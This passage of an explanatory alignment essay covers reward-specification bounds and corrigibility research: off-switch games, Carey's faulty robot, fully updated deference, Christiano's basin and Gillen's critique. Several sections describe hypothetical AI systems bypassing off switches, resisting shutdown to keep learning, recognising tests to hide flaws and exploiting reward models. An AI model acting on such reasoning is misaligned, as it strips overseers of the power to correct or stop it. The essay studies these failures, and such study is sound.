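- I(r\*; r̂) is the mutual information between the true reward and the criterion, in bits. If the designer sends a message of fixed length about the true reward, the message must contain at least this many bits.
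- p is *attainability*. For each outcome, take the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments that might turn out to be real. The highest such probability for any outcome is p.
- b is the baseline. It is the average true reward when a capable agent maximises an arbitrary reward function, plus half the standard deviation of that reward.
- T lies between b and the value of the best policy that someone could choose while knowing nothing about the environment or the true reward. A robot with such a policy would probably just fall over, which is useless but does little harm. Marklund and colleagues call any performance below T catastrophic.
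- D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability T and one with probability b.

With T = 0.5 and b = 0.01, D is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. If p is one in a million, the criterion needs at least 2.33 million bits.

The criterion must identify more than one safe outcome because the designer doesn't know which will be attainable, and dividing by p accounts for this. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the criterion must in effect identify about a million of them, using 2.33 bits for each.

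The 2.33 million bits amount to only about 290 kilobytes. Each answer provides at most one bit, so collecting them all through comparisons would be a large job, but not an impossible one. Gao and colleagues' 100,000 comparisons could provide at most about 4% of the total. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

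But D measures how hard it is to identify *some* safe outcome, which may be much easier than describing one completely. Even if b falls to one in a trillion, D rises only to about 19 bits. To reach a terabyte at T = 0.5, b would have to be about 2^(−16 trillion). It could be that small if almost every detail of an outcome had to be right, but most details of a server log don't affect anyone's safety. The bound is also only a minimum, so a criterion that meets it may still contain the wrong information.

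### Do the assumptions hold?

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome provides no information about any other. The rewards of real outcomes are related. For example, if a blackout on Monday is bad, so is the same blackout on Tuesday. In the news app, a criterion with both attributes needs only two numbers to rank every possible article correctly, and a computer can store them in 64 bits.

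Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, but different groups are independent. The bound is the same, except that p is now the highest attainability of any group. If a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is about one in 1,000, and the bound falls to roughly 2,330 bits. If the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable, the bound stays at 2.33 million bits. Marklund and colleagues think that similar outcomes are about equally attainable, and therefore doubt that generalisation would help much. But they consider only this form of generalisation, and the two-number criterion shows that other forms can help enormously.

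The theorem also assumes no relation between how good an outcome is and whether it is attainable. This might be too pessimistic for an agent working in a world that people have already arranged to suit themselves.

The most important assumption for feedback is that the designer fixes the criterion in advance. Marklund and colleagues expect that an agent could do better if the criterion kept changing while the agent worked. The designer could react to what the agent does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from the environment what the designer wants.

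The million alternatives were necessary only because the designer didn't know which outcomes would be attainable. In the simplified case that Marklund and colleagues use to explain their proof, the bound would fall to D, or 2.33 bits, if the designer found this out first. Feedback could therefore greatly reduce how much the designer has to specify, but only if the agent asks before it acts, the designer can recognise a safe outcome, and the agent doesn't influence the answer. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating can avert a catastrophe.

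### Limited capability

The bound applies to an agent that fully maximises its criterion. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimises less strongly can benefit from a poor criterion, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They start with the policies that tie for best when judged by someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. The agent shifts towards those that score higher on its criterion, with a KL penalty for moving away from an even mixture of them. A parameter λ sets the optimisation pressure. For any information limit above zero, some criterion within that limit and some positive λ give a higher average true value than the starting policies, provided that some of these policies can turn out better than others.

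The proof uses a criterion equal to η times the true reward plus independent noise, where η can be very small. As λ rises from zero, average true value initially grows at a rate of η times the average variance of true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a little optimisation helps.

However, the guaranteed gain may be tiny. Two starting policies worth 0.6 and 0.4 have a variance of 0.01. With η = 0.1, the initial rate is 0.001, so at λ = 1 the average would rise from 0.5 to at most about 0.501. The theorem also provides no way to find the point where gains turn into losses. It shows only that a suitable criterion exists, and a criterion that rewarded misleading headlines could do harm from the first step.

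Limits can still be useful. If the news app can only choose among existing articles, x₂ continues to rise by 0.3 per unit of x₁, and raising average reading time from 10 to 20 raises utility from 4 to 8. The weight of 0.4 fails only when the app can write its own headlines. But Marklund and colleagues point out that limits such as a KL penalty or early stopping also reduce the good that a system can do.

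The table lists the kinds of error in a first specification and what each repair requires.

| Initial error | Can feedback repair it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights on the right attributes | Yes | Examples in which the attributes vary separately |
| A missing attribute | Not by itself; learning settles on the closest criterion it can express | Someone or something that identifies the attribute and adds it |
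| Wrong scores for rare outputs | Yes, if people rate those outputs | New ratings as the system changes, or reweighting if the old data include enough such outputs |
| Several objectives that fit the same feedback | Not with more of the same kind | Other kinds of feedback, or feedback from other environments |
| A wrong assumption about how choices reflect wishes | Not by itself | A better normative assumption |
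| Events that raters cannot observe | No | Access to what actually happened |
| Too little information for a highly capable agent | Unknown if the criterion can keep changing | Limits on capability, or questions before the agent acts |

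## Will a system that starts out roughly right help to correct the rest?

A criterion is much easier to repair if the system cooperates. A system that reports its own mistakes, and lets people change it or switch it off, could start with a poor criterion and still end up with a good one. Researchers call such a system *corrigible*. They disagree about whether a system that is only roughly right will behave this way, and whether it will keep doing so as it becomes more capable.

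### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot with three options. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows how good the action would be.

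Let the robot believe that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Waiting is the better choice because the human blocks the action only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational and knows the action's value, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

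If the robot gives the bad case no probability, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so the robot has no incentive to defer. Even a small chance that the human presses the switch by mistake then makes acting better. If the human chooses wrongly 10% of the time, the robot does better to bypass the switch once it is more than about 95% sure that the action is good. Bypassing the switch is sometimes the right policy. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

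Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain defers so much that it is of little use, though one that is too certain has less reason to defer to a fallible human. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

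The off-switch game is a small example of an *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The human and the robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows the reward function, so the robot treats the human's actions as evidence about it. The robot can therefore keep learning its objective while it works.

### When the human knows too little or reveals too little

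In the game above, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that if the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, the AI may have an incentive to disable its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational.

A robot that deletes old files can illustrate this. Half of the files are duplicates, and deleting one is always worth +10. The others are originals, and deleting one is worth +10 if its project is over and −20 if the project is still running. Only the robot can tell which files are duplicates, and only the human knows which half of the projects are running. If the robot always asks, the human should refuse every deletion in a running project, because each has an expected value of −5 without knowing whether the file is a duplicate. The average result is 5 per file. If the robot deletes duplicates without asking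 and asks only about originals, the average rises to 7.5, so the human is better off being bypassed on duplicates. The robot could do just as well by telling the human which files are duplicates, provided the human believes it.

Even a human who knows enough may not reveal enough for a robot to identify the right goal. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot interprets each human action only as the best way to pursue some goal. If the same action is best for another goal, the robot cannot become certain which goal is right, even if the human never makes a mistake. The paper calls this limit an inference ceiling.

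A hypothetical household robot assigns equal probability to its owner wanting the desk tidied and wanting it left alone. The owner then sits down at the desk. This is the only sensible action for someone who wants the desk left alone, but one of three equally good actions for someone who wants it tidied. The robot's probability for "left alone" therefore rises only to 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%. If tidying is worth +10 when welcome and −1 when unwelcome, its expected value is still +1.75, so the robot tidies.

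The paper proposes that people choose actions that teach the robot what they want, and that the robot expect them to do so. An owner who wanted the desk tidied would then avoid the ambiguous seat, so if the owner sits there, the robot can infer that they don't want the desk tidied. This works only if the robot has the right model of how people teach.

### Carey's robot with a sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an error in a robot's assumptions can prevent a human from correcting it. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus, so the faulty robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the human says about θ can change its choice.

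In 5% of all cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Since the human can never gain more than 2, the game has a negative expected value. Carey then adds an off switch in several ways.

| How shutdown works | What the faulty robot does | Best expected value for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the instruction | Below 0 |
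| The robot is hard-coded to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but the robot can avoid the place where the switch works | Avoids it | Below 0 |
| Hard-coded, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a correct robot | 0 |
| Hard-coded, with a reward equal to what the robot expects if it continues | Shuts down if avoiding the switch costs it slightly, avoids the switch if that gains it slightly | 0.9 or below 0 |

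The theorem about the off-switch game still holds, but it assumes that the robot starts with correct beliefs about which rewards are possible. Carey argues that a shutdown button is most needed when something else has gone wrong, so it should not depend on the rest of the system being right. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, inside a system that has no incentive to remove it. When he wrote, nobody had shown how to build this, though he thought it was feasible.

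Carey chose these cases to show that failure is possible, so they do not indicate how often it would happen. They do show that uncertainty about θ does not protect against an error in the formula that contains θ.

### Deference that ends when the learning ends

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limit of their game, which is that the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself.

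Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection, associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Suppose an AI sees its programmers approach the off switch and concludes that its current goal is wrong, and two other goals seem equally likely to be right. The AI could pursue a compromise worth 4 under either goal. If it shuts down, people will pursue the right goal and achieve a value of 6, so shutting down is better than compromising. But if it avoids shutdown and watches people until it knows which goal is right, it can then achieve 9. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown.

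If one of the two goals is what people want, they benefit from the 9 as well. The danger comes when neither goal is what they want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to ask people about colours but no reason to let them stop it from making paperclips. More observation would not help, because a learner that cannot express the true objective settles on the closest one it can express.

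The AI defers to humans only because it thinks their behaviour depends on the right goal, and if so, it can learn about the goal from that behaviour. Making the AI believe that it can never learn the right goal would therefore not preserve deference, because it would have to think human behaviour is unrelated to the goal, and then it would have no reason to defer.

Defenders of assistance games reply that the fault lies in the AI's initial hypotheses. If these include the true objective and the AI reasons well, it will resist shutdown only when shutdown would be a mistake. This is correct, but people wanted corrigibility largely as protection in case they got the hypotheses wrong. According to Arbital, every set of hypotheses that anyone knew how to write down in 2017 would probably lead to something far from what people want, even after the AI had learned all it could.

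Another reply is that a good reasoner should notice when its hypotheses fail. If people are plainly frightened and want the AI switched off, and this had a one-in-a-billion chance under the AI's theories, the AI should suspect that the right theory is missing. This seems the most promising answer, but it requires an AI that, unlike a standard Bayesian agent, reserves some probability for "none of the above" and knows what to do when that becomes likely. Arbital suggests that a solution might need an AI that can believe its own reasoning will go wrong even after it has considered all the evidence.

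The objection also concerns the long run. An AI has a reason to defer to people as long as it has much to learn from them and no better way to learn it. Designers could use this period to improve the AI's hypotheses. How long the period lasts depends on how fast the AI learns and whether it can steer what it learns, as in riggable reward learning.

### Christiano's broad region

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different basis for corrigibility in 2017. An agent in an assistance game defers because that helps it achieve a long-term goal. Christiano thinks a slight error in the goal could turn such an agent into an adversary. He would rather build an agent that does what its overseer would approve of in the short term. It would shut down when told to because the overseer wants it to. The agent needs only a rough model of human preferences to do this, since people's dislike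 of being misled or prevented from correcting a system is easy to predict.

Most agents prefer successors that share their own goals, so an agent with a distorted copy of human values will probably pass on the distortion. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* recounts Christiano's argument that an agent that wants to satisfy its overseer will instead prefer to build systems that share the overseer's preferences, even if its own version of them is imperfect. It therefore has a reason to want its own errors corrected. Christiano concludes that there is a "broad basin of attraction", a region of imperfect starting points from which systems and their successors move towards better behaviour.

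A commenter compares this to a space probe that accepts new software by radio. Engineers can correct many faults from the ground as long as the probe can receive signals and be reprogrammed, but they lose that ability if they accidentally upload software that stops it from receiving.

Developers may revise a system many times, and each revision could move it out of the region, so the size of the region isn't all that matters. If each revision has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that it happens within 50 revisions is about 40%. Large, poorly understood revisions in a broad region could be more dangerous than small, careful ones in a narrow region.

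Max Harms of MIRI relies on the same idea in *0. CAST*, which proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. Unlike Christiano, he does not expect corrigibility to emerge by itself when developers train systems to satisfy people's immediate preferences. He argues that corrigibility, unlike nearly every other useful goal, gives an agent no reason to protect it from change, so an almost-corrigible agent should help people make it more corrigible. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms acknowledged that essentially no empirical work had been done on the idea. He has since written that his mathematical definition would give an agent terrible incentives, and that the image of a basin hides a critical difficulty in the plan.

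A small change in behaviour may require a large change in the system. If a certain type of neural network can become nearly corrigible but never fully so, the last improvement requires a new design, and the new system may not start inside the region. A commenter in *Any corrigibility naysayers outside of MIRI?* finds the idea of the region fairly plausible, but points out that a system trained only to be corrigible would do nothing. Developers must also train it to complete tasks, and the two kinds of training may work against each other.

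### Can testing find the remaining flaws?

Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, from December 2025, makes the most detailed case against relying on the region. Gillen compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests will reveal leaks and drag but not whether rusted bolts will hold in a storm, so the builders need a theory of waves, salt and metal fatigue.

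Gillen expects testing to remove an AI's visible problems quickly and then stop providing information, leaving flaws that matter only after the AI has carried out many research projects, examined its own reasons for acting and helped to redesign itself. Training can make this worse, since it may remove the evidence of a flaw without removing the flaw. An experiment by Baldo and colleagues offers some support for this, since the reward model they retrained against known exploits was exploitable in new ways.

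A corrigible AI could report its own flaws, but Gillen thinks this would help only a little. Before the situation changes, the AI has to guess what will go wrong, just as its developers do. After the change, it may no longer want to help. A reader suggested that there could be a period in between when the AI notices a problem and reports it. Gillen agreed, but expected many changes to be too fast for this. For example, an agent that realises it no longer endorses a habit may drop it at once. Someone else pointed out that people who leave a religion often do so in stages, with doubts that a pastor could notice early. Gillen called this a decent analogy and agreed that intervening early can sometimes work.

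He also considers whether developers could make the changes easier to observe by introducing them slowly and testing the system throughout, or by reading its written reasoning. He doubts both methods, because a capable system may recognise a test, and its written reasoning may not reveal the flaw until the flaw affects its behaviour.

Gillen concludes that this approach is almost certain to fail. His argument for hidden flaws is good, but his evidence for near-certainty is weaker. That evidence comes from listing ways an imagined AI could pass every test and later go wrong, then judging how plausible they are. Gillen acknowledges that looking for flaws this way can exaggerate the risk, and that one person's list may leave some out. He accepts that better testing and interpretability improve the odds somewhat. In the best outcome he foresees, developers discover in time that they can't find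 the remaining flaws, so they stop and develop systems they understand better instead.

### Wentworth and the one-hose air conditioner

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that people who want to prevent an AI disaster should concentrate on worlds where iterative design fails. In most technical fields, people build something, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth argues that if this works for AI, we will probably survive, so most disasters will happen in worlds where it doesn't.

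The first step is sound, but the second needs another premise. Suppose iteration works in 80% of possible futures, which carry a 5% risk of disaster, and fails in the other 20%, which carry a 50% risk. The futures where iteration fails then account for 10 of the 14 percentage points of total risk, or 71%. But if extra work could remove a quarter of the risk where iteration works and only a twentieth where it fails, it would prevent 1 point of risk in the first case and half a point in the second. Critics add that iteration rarely succeeds or fails completely, and that researchers can sometimes reformulate a problem to make feedback available.

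Wentworth gives the single-hose portable air conditioner as an example of a product with a defect that feedback has not corrected. The machine takes air from the room, heats it and blows it out of the window. Warm air from outside then leaks in to replace it. A second hose avoids this by drawing in outside air to carry away the heat. Buyers can easily compare prices and see that one hose is simpler to install, but few measure how well a machine cools the far side of the room. On Wentworth's account, manufacturers therefore have little reason to make cheap two-hose models.

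Christiano thought the defect was smaller than Wentworth did. He estimated the share of cooling lost as

(outside temperature − room temperature) / (exhaust temperature − room temperature).

With 90°F outside, 80°F inside and exhaust air at 115°F, for instance, the loss is 10/35, or 29%. Christiano estimated a loss of 25–30%, so a second hose would increase the temperature difference between outside and inside by 33–43%. Wentworth was willing to bet $1,000 at even odds that the increase would be at least 50%. The size of the loss matters because a buyer who gives up a quarter of the cooling for a cheaper and simpler machine may be making a sensible choice.

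In April 2022, Wentworth's *Preregistration* set out a test in advance. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports that, on the agreed measure, the second hose helped much less than either man had predicted. Wentworth also concluded that the measure had mostly failed to capture what they intended. One later correction measured cooling against the room's temperature with the machine off. With the fan on high, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F. That would put the benefit well above both the 33–43% and the 50%, but Wentworth warned readers to be suspicious of any analysis he had not registered in advance.

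The test measured a machine, not what buyers know about it, so it couldn't settle whether the market had overlooked a defect. It is more useful as an example of how hard it is to choose a good measure. Two careful people arguing about hidden defects agreed on a success criterion that turned out to be weakly specified. They noticed the problem because the result surprised them both, and a single trial was enough to suggest a better measure. If the result had matched one of their predictions, they might never have examined the criterion.

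### What fills the gaps in a contract

People also give each other incomplete instructions. Someone hired to stack boxes quickly will not usually block the fire exit with them, even if the contract doesn't mention fire exits. In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed a comparison between reward functions and such contracts, because nobody can specify the right behaviour for every situation in advance. They argued that institutions such as law and culture supply many of the terms missing from human contracts, and that AI systems would need some way to draw on those institutions.

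Workers fill the gaps partly because they know what others expect. Language models are trained on so much text about law and custom that they can often identify these expectations too. But a system can identify a rule and still break it, as the CheatBench results showed.

Workers who exploit a gap in their contract may also lose their job or reputation, or be sued. The nearest equivalent for a machine is a penalty in training, which applies only to behaviour that somebody detects. Employees have interests of their own that a contract must work around, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute a machine's misalignment only to the failure to specify the right reward. That would make machines easier to align than employees if developers could reliably give a system whatever goal they chose, but training may also produce goals that nobody specified.

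### What each side would have to show

Those who expect a roughly right system to help would have to show that it reveals flaws its developers did not already know about. To test this, one team could plant a flaw that appears only in situations missing from the usual tests. A second team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, would then try to improve the system with the system's help. If the flaw became rarer over several rounds, and more so than when the team worked without the system's help, this would be evidence for Christiano's region. The teams would need to repeat the experiment with more capable systems, and after the system had helped to change its own design.

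Supporters of assistance games would also have to show that a system detects when the true objective is missing from its hypotheses, and that it then defers instead of choosing the closest substitute. They could test this by leaving out the true objective on purpose.

The doubters have shown that such systems can fail, but not that they usually will. To support Gillen's stronger conclusion, they would have to show that most systems that pass a wide range of tests and report flaws honestly later resist correction when they have more knowledge or freedom. They would also have to show that slower changes or better monitoring don't prevent this. To support Wentworth's advice, they would need evidence that work on futures where iteration fails can reduce the risk more than improving iteration would.

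If a system reported planted flaws, that would be only moderate evidence about much more capable systems, because planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones and present systems may not be able to hide a flaw from their developers. It would be more informative if a system could recognise a flaw but did not report it, because greater ability alone would not fix that.
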